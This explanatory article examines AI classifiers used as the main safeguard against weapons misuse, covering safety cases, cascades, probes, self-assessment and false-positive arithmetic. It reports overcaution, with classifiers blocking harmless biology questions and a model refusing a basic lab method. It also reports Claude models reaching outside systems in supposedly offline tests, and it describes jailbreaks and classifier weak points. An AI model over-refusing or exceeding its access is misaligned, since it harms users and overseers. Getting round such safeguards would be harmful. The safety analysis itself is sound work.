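# Risks of Relying on AI Classifiers as the Main Safeguard for Other AI Systems

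## What it means to rely on a classifier as the main safeguard

Companies that build large AI models try to stop people from using them for serious harm, such as making weapons or breaking into computer systems. One of their tools is the classifier, a second, usually smaller model that scores a piece of text and labels it harmful or harmless. It checks the conversations of another model, called the protected model. Email providers and social media platforms have filtered content in a similar way for about two decades, but AI developers now rely on the method more heavily. In May 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, first released models with classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons. Its published argument that its strongest models are safe in that respect now depends on these classifiers.

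### The path of one request

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to grow a particular virus. The user may be a student, a vaccine developer (making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against), or, very rarely, someone who wants to hurt people. An input classifier scores the question before the protected model receives it. If the score is above a set threshold, the system blocks the request. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a set-up that also logs the incident. What the user sees next varies between systems. When the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, block a biology question, they send it to a model with weaker biological skills (Anthropic, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026).

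If the question passes, the protected model writes a response. The developer has trained the model to decline harmful requests (refusal training), so the response may be a refusal. If the model answers instead, an output classifier scores the text as the model writes it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an output classifier that estimates at every step whether the complete answer would be harmful, so that the system can cut it off partway.

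Offline monitoring means reviewing conversations after they have ended, rather than blocking them in real time. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes one version, in which software summarizes many exchanges and looks for patterns that no single message would reveal. Staff can then warn the user or close the account.

Any of these checks can make two kinds of error. A false positive is harmless content that the system blocks or flags, as when it turns the vaccine developer away. A false negative is harmful content that it lets through. Some false negatives are accidents, and others come from jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to give answers its safeguards should stop. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work for most harmful questions in a domain and, as Sharma and colleagues put it, in effect turn the model into one without safeguards.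 Developers search for these by red-teaming, which means paying or inviting people to test a safeguard by trying to defeat it.

A layered defence combines several safeguards so that one can catch what another misses. People usually picture it as a stack of Swiss cheese slices, where each slice covers the holes in the one before it as long as the holes fall in different places. When two safeguards miss the same cases more often than they would by chance, engineers call this correlated failure, and the second safeguard adds less protection than it appears to.

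### A test for "main safeguard"

Checking which safeguards the developer's safety argument depends on is more informative than listing the layers, because a list doesn't show how much each one contributes.

Developers increasingly write that argument down as a safety case, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines as a step-by-step argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for how it will be used. For misuse, the simplest such argument is inability, meaning that the model cannot help much with a weapon, so it hardly matters who gets access. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, treats inability as a core reason why a developer might not need heightened protections. Clymer and colleagues instead imagine an assistant that can give a novice real help, so the case has to rest on the safeguards, which they expected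 might soon become "load bearing".

A classifier is the main safeguard, however many other measures the developer lists, if the safety case's conclusion doesn't follow without it, even with everything else in place. A catastrophe might still be unlikely without the classifier, but the developer would no longer have given good grounds for thinking so.

### Anthropic's argument of February 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) is a useful test case because it sets out the company's reasoning step by step. One part covers individuals or small groups who might use Claude to make known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic judged its models' contribution to that risk to be "very low but not negligible".

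That verdict covers two groups of models. The weaker group includes Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic argues that these models are not capable enough to add much catastrophic risk, even if attackers had full access to them. It lists no blocking classifiers among their protections, so the test makes no difference for this group.

Anthropic wrote that the stronger group of models, headed by Claude Opus 4.6, "potentially" has the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical education make such weapons, and that it was highly uncertain about this. The evidence is mixed. In one trial, participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who used an earlier model, Claude Opus 4, with its safeguards removed scored 63% on an expert-graded rubric, while those with only the internet scored 25%. The ratio of 2.53 was slightly below 2.8, Anthropic's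 threshold for stronger protections, and every participant's plan contained critical failures. Anthropic did not repeat the trial for Opus 4.6. It requires the stronger protections for any model that is about as capable as Opus 4 or more capable.

When a safety argument can no longer rest on the model being unable to help someone make a biological weapon, it has to rest on how hard that help is to get. Making such a weapon takes months, and a novice would probably need dozens of answers along the way. To get them from a guarded model, the novice would need a jailbreak that works on nearly every question without making the answers worse. Many such jailbreaks are public and get around the refusal training of most of today's AI models, but Anthropic knew of no public ones that worked against models protected by its classifiers. It considered it unlikely that someone would find or buy a secret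 jailbreak, steal the model, or abuse an exemption, which is permission for a vetted user or customer to use a model without the blocking classifier.

The public jailbreaks would work on Claude too if it had no classifiers, because they defeat refusal training. Anthropic itself wrote that without such safeguards, attackers would probably have "a relatively easy time" getting persistent guidance. A year earlier, Sharma and colleagues had measured the difference classifiers make in an automated test on jailbreak attempts held out from training. Their system refused 14% of the attempts without classifiers and more than 95% with them.

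The other measures that Anthropic lists could not replace the classifier, because most of them exist to support it. The company pays outsiders to find ways past it, vets the customers allowed to use the model without it, and guards the model's files so that nobody can run a copy that lacks it. These measures lose much of their purpose if the public version has no classifier. Offline monitoring could help somewhat on its own, but Anthropic had "de-emphasized" it as not actionable enough. In a footnote, Anthropic says that if the output classifiers went down and harmful questions received answers, it would regard this as somewhat like a period with universal jailbreaks available, though worse.

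Some reasons for calm would remain without the classifier, since few people attempt mass murder with biological weapons, and practical laboratory skill may matter more than anything a chatbot can write. But Anthropic did not base its rating on these points. It noted that experts disagree about practical skill, and gave that disagreement as one reason it could not say how much its models would really help. For the stronger models and known weapons, the classifier therefore meets the test for a main safeguard. It does not meet the test for *novel* biological weapons, because Anthropic still argued in the same document that the models were not capable enough, and mentioned classifiers only as a possible future measure.

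The most questionable premise is that an attacker needs months of help. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's next report, the blogger thezvi (2026) objects that an attacker might be stuck at only one point or a few, in which case a single exchange could help a great deal. Anthropic conceded in February that it had no confident view on this and that it would be less confident in the safeguards if short exchanges were enough. If the objection is right, the argument depends even more on the classifier, which would have to catch the one question that matters instead of only making a long run of successful questions very difficult.

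A later incident came close to trying this test in practice. Anthropic discovered that from May 2025 to April 2026 its biological classifiers had not run on traffic from the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the company retroactively raised its February risk rating from "very low" to "low", although its staff had found no clearly concerning misuse in that traffic. The rating changed because the February assessment had relied on coverage that did not exist, and because Anthropic now thought other unknown gaps were more likely.

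### Why a developer might choose this

One good reason to rely on a classifier is that a developer can change it without retraining the model it protects. Sharma and colleagues train theirs from a "constitution", a set of written rules on what to allow and what to block. To cover a new danger, the developer edits the rules, generates new training examples from them and retrains only the classifier.

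Fable 5 is the best illustration so far. Anthropic's assessments showed that the model could significantly help someone developing a biological weapon, so the company launched it with almost all biology questions blocked. Over several weeks, it then rewrote the rules with advice from experts and retrained the classifier. In its tests, the system diverted about 85% fewer biology questions to the weaker model. Anthropic says the alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months, including from people who never ask about biology. That is a serious argument, but it would be stronger with an equally precise figure for how often the new classifier misses harmful and dual-use research questions. The company said only that it would still "generally trigger" on them. Repairs after a successful attack can also be quick. In its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025),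 Anthropic expected many to take one to ten days, though by February 2026 it admitted that they had taken longer than it had hoped.

Classifiers also now need little compute. The early system of Sharma and colleagues added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model and raised the share of refused requests in ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al., 2026) reported a system that used one fortieth as much compute as its baseline classifier and had a refusal rate of 0.05% on real traffic. With compute use and refusals this low, developers have little reason to leave the classifier out, and customers outside biology have little reason to demand its removal.

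Developers can also test a classifier by giving a red team a fixed set of forbidden questions and recording how long each person takes to get answers. Clymer and colleagues plot these records as curves of effort against harmful requests fulfilled, and use the curves to estimate how many would-be attackers would give up. They suggest measuring account bans separately, with a different red team, because constant bans would interrupt the search for jailbreaks and make the results erratic. The resulting estimate can go into a safety case and outsiders can dispute it, but it applies only to the version tested. In its May 2025 report, Anthropic warned that its large red-teaming exercises had used earlier classifiers, and that the smaller classifiers it deployed might be less robust. By 2026 it generally ran a dedicated bug bounty before any significant change.

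### Social media as a precedent

AI classifiers of this kind have only a short record, and much of it comes from the companies that depend on them. Social media moderation has a longer record. In both cases, a company writes rules and has software apply them to more text than people could read, and some users study the software to get around it. Tech Policy Press' *AI's Content Moderation Moment Is Here* calls the present state of moderation "awful" but recommends learning from more than a decade of argument over what platforms should take down. *Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation* (2024) points out that AI companies already face accusations of political bias much like those against the platforms.

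The comparison has limits that affect how much of the older evidence applies. If a platform's filter misses a public post, other users can report it and researchers can count it. Chatbot conversations are private, so the only person who sees a false negative may be the one who wanted the answer. Anthropic had this problem when its contractors searched closed forums for universal jailbreaks and found none. The company could not tell whether there were none to find or the contractors had failed to get into the right places.

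The harms are also far rarer and far graver, since a single event might kill a great many people. The base rate, which is the share of all traffic that is actually harmful, appears to be tiny for biological weapons. The Next Web reports that when Anthropic searched the roughly 133 million contractor exchanges that had bypassed its classifiers, it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 of these came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate red-teaming. The proportion may differ among the general public, but it gives an idea of the scale. A platform sees enough real violations every day to estimate its error rates from them, while an AI developer has to work largely from staged attacks and invented examples.

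People write most of what appears on social media, whereas an AI developer's own model writes the answers that its classifier checks. Unlike a platform, the developer can train the writer of the text, stop an answer partway through, or pass the question to a weaker model. But a missed violation can also do more harm. Someone who gets a forbidden post past a platform's filter already had the content, while someone who gets past an AI classifier may learn something they didn't know, and can then ask the model what to do if their first attempt to use it fails.

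## How classifier safeguards are built and run

AI developers rarely see anyone try to make a chemical weapon, so they have few real examples to train a classifier on. To address this, Sharma and colleagues had language models write training examples for their 2025 system. Anthropic has since replaced that system, but its successor is also trained on model-written examples, as is at least one classifier that anyone can download.

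### From written rules to a trained classifier

The constitution has two halves, one for harmful content and one for harmless content. For chemical weapons, the harmful half includes acquiring restricted chemicals, purifying them and scaling up their production. The harmless half includes explaining high-school chemistry, describing household chemicals and listing common medications. Sharma and colleagues found that the classifier refused too much unless they spelled out what was allowed. When they later wanted fewer false positives, they began by expanding the harmless half.

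The examples come from a "helpful-only" model, which is trained to be helpful but not to refuse. It writes questions for the categories in the constitution, then harmful and harmless answers to them, and another model removes any refusals. Software makes more examples by translating the originals, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. The researchers also give a model descriptions of known attacks and ask it to invent new ones. They add ordinary questions from contractors so that the classifier learns what harmless text looks like.

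The researchers fine-tune a language model on these examples, meaning they train an existing model further on one narrow task, in this case telling harmful text from harmless text. Sharma and colleagues compared their fine-tuned classifiers with three versions of a simpler method, prompting a general model to judge the text. The fine-tuned classifiers stopped more jailbreaks, refused less ordinary traffic and used less compute than any of the three.

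*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from the company Astroware AI, describes an open-weight classifier, which anyone can download and run, built the same way. Its constitution is much more detailed, with 46 policies split into 2,940 subcategories. For each harmful subcategory, the developers generated matching harmless prompts that keep the topic and the alarming vocabulary but change the intent, so that the classifier can't succeed by spotting keywords. They also spread both kinds of prompt across 46 languages, because a classifier may otherwise learn to treat an unusual language as a sign of attack. On seven public benchmarks, the smaller of the two versions wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless prompts and missed 9.5% of harmful ones. HaloGuard checks only prompts so far, and classifiers for the answers are due in later releases.

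### Checking the question, then the answer

Sharma and colleagues trained the input classifier of the 2025 design to block both harmful questions and prompts that try to set up a code with the protected model. They included the second kind because the output classifier receives only the answer, which would not explain what the code stood for.

The output classifier has a harder job, because it has to decide before the answer is complete. It makes a new estimate after every token (a word or part of a word), and a single estimate above the threshold stops the answer, so the highest one along the way settles the matter:

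block if max(p₁, p₂, …, p_T) > threshold

Here p₁ is the estimated probability of harm after the first token, and p_T is the estimate after the last. A single high estimate is enough to cut off a harmless answer, and low estimates afterwards can't reverse that. To prepare the classifier for this rule, Sharma and colleagues first trained it on each estimate separately and then gradually shifted to the running maximum. Training on the maximum from the start can be unstable because the classifier then learns only from the token with the highest estimate.

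Stopping an answer partway also depends on ordinary software working correctly. During testing, a bug let people receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer, which made it look as if one participant had found a universal jailbreak.

The first prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it useless as a product. A later version, with smaller classifiers and new thresholds, produced the figures people usually cite: 0.38 percentage points more refusals and 23.7% more compute. The researchers chose those thresholds by testing many combinations for the two classifiers and keeping the one that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false positives.

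The refusal figure is uncertain. It represents about 19 extra refusals in a random sample of 5,000 conversations, and Sharma and colleagues noted that the difference was not statistically significant. It also applies only to rules about chemical weapons. With a constitution that also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the same method had a false-positive rate of about 1.74% on real traffic. The breadth of the rules can evidently change the rate by much more than the few tenths of a percentage point that people usually debate.

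### Reading the answer together with the question

One of the 2025 classifiers sees only the question and the other sees only the answer, so a harmful exchange can get through if each half looks innocent by itself. Anthropic's successor system, which Cunningham and colleagues described in January 2026, instead uses an exchange classifier, which scores the answer together with the conversation that led to it while the protected model is still writing. This didn't require a new kind of training, because the existing input classifier worked well when it was also given the answer. Red-teamers found fewer than half as many serious weaknesses per attempt in the new system as in the older design.

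However, the safeguards now took 50% more compute because a larger model had to read every answer. The rest of the paper is mostly about reducing that compute.

### Cheap checks first

Most conversations have nothing to do with weapons, so running a compute-heavy classifier on all of them is wasteful. A cascade runs a lighter classifier on every conversation and passes only the suspicious ones to a better classifier. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's summary of its new system, compares this to referring a request to a manager. Frequent false alarms from the first classifier are acceptable because a flag at this stage leads to a second check rather than a refusal.

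The average cost per exchange is easy to work out:

average cost = cheap check + share escalated × expensive check

In the first cascade that Cunningham and colleagues built, the first-stage classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and escalated roughly 10% of traffic to it. If the second stage uses 1 unit of compute per check, the cascade averages 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 units, less than half the compute needed to run the second stage every time. The first stage uses about 77% of that average because it runs on everything. Making the second stage more efficient would therefore save little, and the researchers needed a first stage that used much less compute.

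A cascade can't catch a case that its first stage misses, because the second stage never receives it. Suppose the first stage escalates 95% of harmful exchanges and the second catches 98% of those it receives. Together they catch 0.95 × 0.98, or about 93%, and even a perfect second stage would raise this only to 95%. Cunningham and colleagues set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of examples from their internal red-teaming. This is sensible, but it gives less assurance about attacks that don't resemble those examples.

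The first stage of a cascade should look for something broad and hard to hide, even if that sends a lot of harmless material onward. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an example from the company's search of its own records. Anthropic was looking for cases in which Claude models had gained access to real outside systems during security tests that were supposed to have no internet connection. A first scan of about 141,000 transcripts, which relied on a search by an AI agent, found three incidents. The search had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth, and staff noticed these transcripts only in August, while collecting files for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then used a simple first stage to scan roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed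 the 9.2 million flagged transcripts, or about 2%. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

OpenAI seems to have followed this principle in its biology safeguards. According to Cunningham and colleagues, who cite the company's 2025 documents, the first of its two tiers is a fast classifier that determines only whether a text is about biology. Anthropic's first stage checks for jailbreak attempts instead. A text's topic is probably easier to recognize than its intent, and an attacker would have to disguise the whole subject to get past a topic filter. But the filter also sends harmless text, such as biology homework, to the second tier, so the share of traffic it escalates can't fall much below the share that is about biology.

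### Probes

A probe makes the first stage almost free by reusing work that the protected model has already done. As a language model processes text, it computes a large set of internal numbers, called activations, for every token. A linear probe is a weighted sum of these numbers:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

The a's are activations, the w's are weights, and b is a constant. Training the probe means finding weights that give harmful exchanges high scores and harmless ones low scores. The system flags an exchange if its score is above a threshold.

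Cunningham and colleagues use Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, to illustrate how much computation a probe saves. A probe that uses the activations from all of the model's layers needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Even a small separate classifier, with 4 billion parameters, needs about 8 billion, or some 21,000 times as many.

Each training example has one label for the whole exchange, but the probe has to score every token, and a harmful exchange may begin exactly like a harmless one. Ordinary training would push the probe's scores toward 50% on these shared openings. Cunningham and colleagues instead give the most weight to the tokens where the probe is most confident of harm, so it can score a harmless opening as harmless without penalty. They also average the scores over 16 tokens at a time during training so that one odd word doesn't trigger a flag.

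In the final system, the probe scores every exchange and escalates about 5.5% of them to a fine-tuned classifier. The verdict then combines the two scores in nearly equal parts, because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. With a first stage that costs practically nothing, the formula gives an average of 0.055 units, about an eighth of the earlier 0.43. That matches the eightfold saving that the researchers report. Their comparison of the four designs is as follows:

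| Design | Compute used by the safeguards (first row = 100) | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The 40-fold reduction in compute compares the system in the last row with the exchange classifier, which uses the most compute of any design in the table. Compared with the older generation in the first row, the reduction is about 29-fold. Anthropic estimates that the final system would add roughly 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4.

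Progress on refusals is much less clear. Anthropic describes the 0.05% rate as an 87% drop from the original system, which is correct relative to the 0.38 points measured in early 2025. But the older generation in the table refused only 0.073% of real traffic, and the drop from that rate is about a third. Both intermediate designs also refused less than the final one. Refusal rates depend partly on the thresholds researchers choose. For the first two designs, they set the thresholds so that each would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The 0.05% figure comes from a month of "shadow deployment" on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025, in which the system scored real conversations without acting on the scores.

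### Google's probes and the problem of long prompts

Google also uses probes in the public versions of Gemini. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind them, which concerns requests for help with cyberattacks and covers only the user's input. These requests are hard to identify because they look much like requests from people defending a network, and somewhat like everyday programming questions.

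The main difficulty the researchers found was prompt length. Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, and a simple probe that averages its scores over the whole prompt missed 99% of the attacks in very long ones, because a short harmful passage hardly changes the average. One probe that used only the highest scores missed none of the long attacks but flagged 44% of harmless long prompts. The researchers settled on a probe that averages scores over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average. It missed 3% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the harmless long prompts. Training a probe directly on long prompts was another option, but it raised the cost of training 22-fold.

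The chosen probe also missed 26% of attacks that built up over several turns of conversation, about twice the share that Gemini 2.5 Flash missed when the researchers prompted it to act as a classifier. But the probe wrongly flagged fewer legitimate security questions that resemble attacks, 6.7% compared with 14.1% for Flash. Both false-positive rates would be too high if such questions made up most of the traffic.

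Kramár and colleagues then combined the two in a cascade that differs from Anthropic's in having two thresholds. The system passes prompts that score below the lower threshold, treats those above the upper one as attacks, and sends only those in between to Flash. This cascade had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at about one fiftieth of the cost, though the error bars are wide and often overlap. The weighting counts a false positive on an ordinary prompt ten times as heavily as a missed attack. The upper threshold saves compute on obvious attacks, but it also means that Flash doesn't check a harmless prompt with a very high score. In Anthropic's cascade, a flag from the probe always leads to a second check before the system refuses.

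### What happens after a flag

Anthropic runs several classifiers at once, each for a particular kind of harm. A flag does not always end the conversation. If a classifier detects that someone may be generating spam or malware, the system can instead add instructions to the protected model's prompt to steer its answer. To detect images of child sexual abuse, Anthropic's own products use an older technique that compares a digital fingerprint of each uploaded image with databases of known material.

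Sending a request to a weaker model is less disruptive than refusing it, but it can make a product noticeably worse for people doing difficult, harmless work, even when the safeguard refuses almost nothing. In September 2026 Anthropic released the same model under two names, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The software blogger paddo (2026) points out in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that Anthropic's own results show a gap of 5.1 points between them on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. The company attributes the gap to cyber safeguards that interfered with tasks unrelated to hacking. In July, users of the earlier Fable 5 had complained that the model had become less capable. According to paddo, an outside test then showed that the model had not changed and that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Claude Opus 4.8.

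Those users could in principle find out what had happened, but Anthropic planned safeguards for Fable 5 that users would not see for one category of request, help with developing advanced language models. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* quotes the company's explanation that, instead of switching models, the system would make Fable 5 less effective by changing the prompt, adjusting the model's activations or applying small changes to its weights. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Secrecy makes it harder for an attacker to tell which requests trigger the safeguard. However, an honest user who gets a worse answer has no reason to complain about a classifier, so the company loses one way of learning about false positives.

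### Self-assessment

All the classifiers described so far work before or during the answer. In February 2026 Anthropic still gave little weight to checking conversations afterwards, but since June it has used a new method to do so. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how, after each response, the system gives Claude a short extra instruction to assess the conversation. Claude states whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, and adds a sentence of explanation.

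This takes little extra compute, for much the same reason that probes do. A separate classifier has to read the conversation from the beginning, but Claude has just processed it and the results are still in memory, so it only has to process the instruction and generate a few tokens of output. According to 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese news report on the method, the assessment adds less than 2% to the conversation's compute. Users don't see the assessment, and it isn't added to the conversation that Claude sees later.

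This training also relies on examples from a model. 凤凰网 reports that a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, applied Anthropic's safety rules to conversations and wrote assessments, which Claude learned to imitate. Claude was trained to reproduce only the assessments, not the conversations, so that it would not pick up bad habits from the harmful material. A second stage rewarded Claude for, among other things, choosing the correct categories and giving urgency scores close to the stronger model's. The method seems to work better in larger models. Of the four sizes tested, the smallest caught about 16% of violations and the largest 96%, both with a false-positive rate of 1%. Claude also caught most cases of fraud when trained without any examples of fraud, which suggests that it was not just matching patterns it had learned for each category.

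In a test on Claude Fable 5 by Zhang and colleagues, with false positives held to 1%, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had marked as possibly harmful, and 94% of the highest-priority cases. These figures measure agreement with the stronger classifier, so the real detection rate could be higher or lower. If both overlook a harmful conversation, the figures don't include the miss. If self-assessment catches one that the stronger classifier overlooked, the test counts it as a false positive. This is a practical concern, because Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified. Benchmarks can also label harmless prompts as harmful. When the developers of *HaloGuard 1.0* examined the harmful prompts that their classifier had apparently missed, they concluded that most were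 mistakes in the benchmarks. They had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it is plausible.

A model that an attacker has already fooled may not reliably report the attack. Anthropic does not use the model's self-assessment to block anything. In a test of self-assessment as a real-time block, 凤凰网 reports, attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%, because attackers could see when an attempt had failed and try another. Running the assessment afterwards gives them no such signal. Every night the system groups the flags by organization, and accounts with several serious flags in one day go to the safety team. One such investigation found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse by a single customer, which Anthropic reported to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children.

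## Thresholds, rare misuse and wrongly blocked users

Staff who review a classifier's flags can't treat each one as proof of misuse, because some harmless conversations score higher than some harmful ones. A vaccine researcher's blunt question about growing a virus may score higher than an attacker's carefully worded one. Where the scores overlap, no threshold can separate the two groups. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful conversations but also blocks more harmless ones, and raising it does the opposite.

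Anthropic's diagram for Fable 5 arranges biology requests from clearly harmless to clearly harmful, with dual-use research, which could serve either medicine or weapons, in between. At launch, the classifier blocked harmful and dual-use requests plus a wide "safety margin" of requests that were very likely harmless. Anthropic was this cautious partly because skilled attackers disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research.

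A developer can reduce both kinds of error at once only by building a better classifier, one that produces less overlap between the scores of harmful and harmless requests. The August 2026 update to Fable 5 may have both improved the classifier and moved the boundary. Anthropic says the retrained classifier is better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones, but the diagram also shows the boundary moving toward the harmful end. Without miss rates for the two versions, outsiders can't tell how much of the drop in diverted questions came from better accuracy and how much from a more permissive boundary.

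### Why most flags are wrong

When misuse is rare, even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms. Bayes' rule, a formula for working out how likely something is in light of new evidence, gives the share of flags that are correct:

share of flags that are correct = (c × b) / (c × b + f × (1 − b))

Here b is the base rate, c is the share of harmful conversations the classifier catches, and f is the share of harmless conversations it flags.

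Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations, of which 100 (1 in 100,000) are harmful. A classifier that catches 95% of the harmful conversations and flags 0.1% of the harmless ones would produce 95 correct flags and about 10,000 false ones. Only about 0.94% of its flags would be correct.

The table adds two other thresholds for the same imaginary classifier, with invented but plausible error rates.

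| Threshold | Harmful conversations caught, out of 100 | Harmless conversations flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80 | 1,000 (0.01%) | 7.4% |
| Middle | 95 | 10,000 (0.1%) | 0.94% |
| Low | 99 | 100,000 (1%) | 0.10% |

At the low threshold, the classifier catches four more harmful conversations than at the middle one, but it also flags 90,000 more harmless ones. To catch 95% of misuse and have half of its flags be correct, it could flag only about one in 105,000 harmless conversations.

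The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on the base rate. If 1 conversation in 1,000 were harmful, which might be realistic for something like spam, about 49% of the flags at the middle threshold would be correct. For biological weapons, the base rate may be far lower than in the example. Contractor traffic that bypassed Anthropic's classifiers contained only about one high-risk transcript per two million exchanges, excluding Anthropic's own teams and red-teaming.

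A large company could still afford to have people check the flags. At five minutes each, 10,100 conversations take about 840 hours, or 21 working weeks for one person. Staying attentive may be harder, because a reviewer would find only one harmful conversation in every 106 and could easily get used to dismissing flags. A second classifier can help by filtering the flags before review. If it keeps 95% of the correct flags and only 1% of the false ones, the reviewer receives about 90 correct flags and 100 false ones. This assumes that the second classifier makes different mistakes from the first.

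A single flag might justify sending one question to a weaker model, since a mistake does the user little harm, but an automatic ban needs much better evidence. If every flagged conversation came from a different user, banning all those users would shut out about 10,000 harmless people to remove 95 harmful ones. Waiting for several flags helps less than one might expect, because false flags aren't random. If they were, a harmless user would have a one-in-a-billion chance of getting three in three conversations. A virologist who triggers the classifier on Monday will probably ask similar questions on Tuesday, so repeated flags pick out people in certain jobs as well as people with bad intentions.

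### YouTube in spring 2020

YouTube normally uses software to find suspicious videos and people to judge them. According to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), reviewers clear millions of machine-flagged videos every quarter. When the pandemic sent many reviewers home in March 2020, YouTube tried acting on machine flags without most of its usual human review.

YouTube chose to let software remove videos that nobody had reviewed, knowing that some would be harmless. The alternative it saw was to remove only as much as its remaining reviewers could check, which would have kept accuracy high but left more harmful videos online. For violent extremism and child safety, it accepted lower accuracy in order to catch as much as possible.

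Tubefilter (2020) reported that YouTube's removals rose from 6.1 million videos in the first quarter to 11.4 million in the second, its highest quarterly total ever. TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* gives a lower first-quarter figure, 5.6 million, which fits better with YouTube's statement that removals had more than doubled. Removals for violent extremism rose from about 260,000 to 921,000. Child safety was the largest category, with 3.8 million videos, according to Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation*. Some of these showed dares or challenges that people had posted innocently.

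To limit the damage to uploaders, YouTube did not issue strikes, the formal penalties against a channel, for removals without human review unless it was very confident that the video broke the rules. It also assigned extra resources to appeals. According to MyJoyOnline, appeals nearly doubled, from 165,941 in the first quarter to 325,439 in the second. The share that succeeded rose from 25% to 50%, so the number of reinstated videos rose from about 41,000 to 161,000.

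It would be easy to conclude that the software was wrong half the time. But the 50% applies only to videos whose owners appealed, which were less than 3% of removals. These owners were not a random sample, since people who know they have broken the rules have less reason to appeal. The 161,000 reinstated videos were about 1.4% of all removals. If YouTube decided those appeals correctly, this is the lowest the error rate could have been, and the true figure depends on the removals that nobody appealed:

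share of removals that were wrong ≈ 1.4% + 97% × (share of unappealed removals that were wrong)

If 5% of the unappealed removals were wrong, the total would be about 6%. If 30% were wrong, it would be about 31%.

YouTube's account suggests that the real figure was well above the minimum. Reviewers normally clear millions of flagged videos a quarter, but in spring 2020 many flags led directly to removal. If reviewers would have cleared one million of the 11.4 million removed videos, the error rate would be about 9%. Many owners of wrongly removed videos may never have appealed, especially if their channel didn't receive a strike. Axios reports that 42% of the removed videos had no views, so their owners may have had little reason to appeal.

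The false-positive rate is the share of all harmless videos that YouTube removed. It would be much lower than the true share of removals that were wrong, because most uploads are harmless. We can't tell from the appeals how many harmful videos the software missed.

### Biologists and security engineers in 2026

Developers of AI classifiers usually report false positives as an average over all traffic, which can hide how often a few users are wrongly blocked. Suppose 0.5% of conversations are about biology and a classifier wrongly blocks a tenth of them. The overall rate would be 0.05%, the same as the refusal rate Anthropic measured for its 2026 system, but a biologist would be blocked in about one in ten conversations about biology.

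A small anonymous test from before the August update, seconds0's *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, found errors concentrated in this way. The tester gave Fable 5 a set of 120 harmless multiple-choice exam questions, and the classifier blocked 43. It blocked all 15 questions in high-school biology, including one about natural selection in giraffes, and 11 of 15 in virology. It blocked none of the 45 in mathematics, philosophy and econometrics. Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, answered all 120. Fifteen questions per subject are too few for a precise rate, but the pattern matches Anthropic's statement that it had launched the model with almost all biology blocked.

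The August update was meant to help with everyday questions, such as what a lab result means, rather than with professional research. Fable 5 still routes questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Claude Opus 5. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* likewise limits biology and chemistry researchers to Opus models for now. Anthropic acknowledges that useful research can look dangerous. For example, scientists developing captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, isolated toxic components of snake venom that make blood pressure drop sharply.

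Opus models have biology safeguards too. In September 2026 the researchers Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick asked several models about a laboratory method that uses saponin, a soap-like plant compound, to break open human cells in patient samples so that microbes are easier to detect. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, while the older Opus 5 and four open-weight models answered (bede.im, *Asking open models about molecular biology*, 2026). Quick, an expert in the field, graded Opus 5's answer 75% and the open-weight models' answers between 60% and 85%. The test was a single question that Quick had written, but the post also describes erratic behaviour over a longer period, which makes it hard for researchers to plan their work. In the same week that Opus refused to explain what a *k*-mer is (a basic genetics term for a short DNA sequence of fixed length), it freely discussed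 the genomes of disease-causing viruses.

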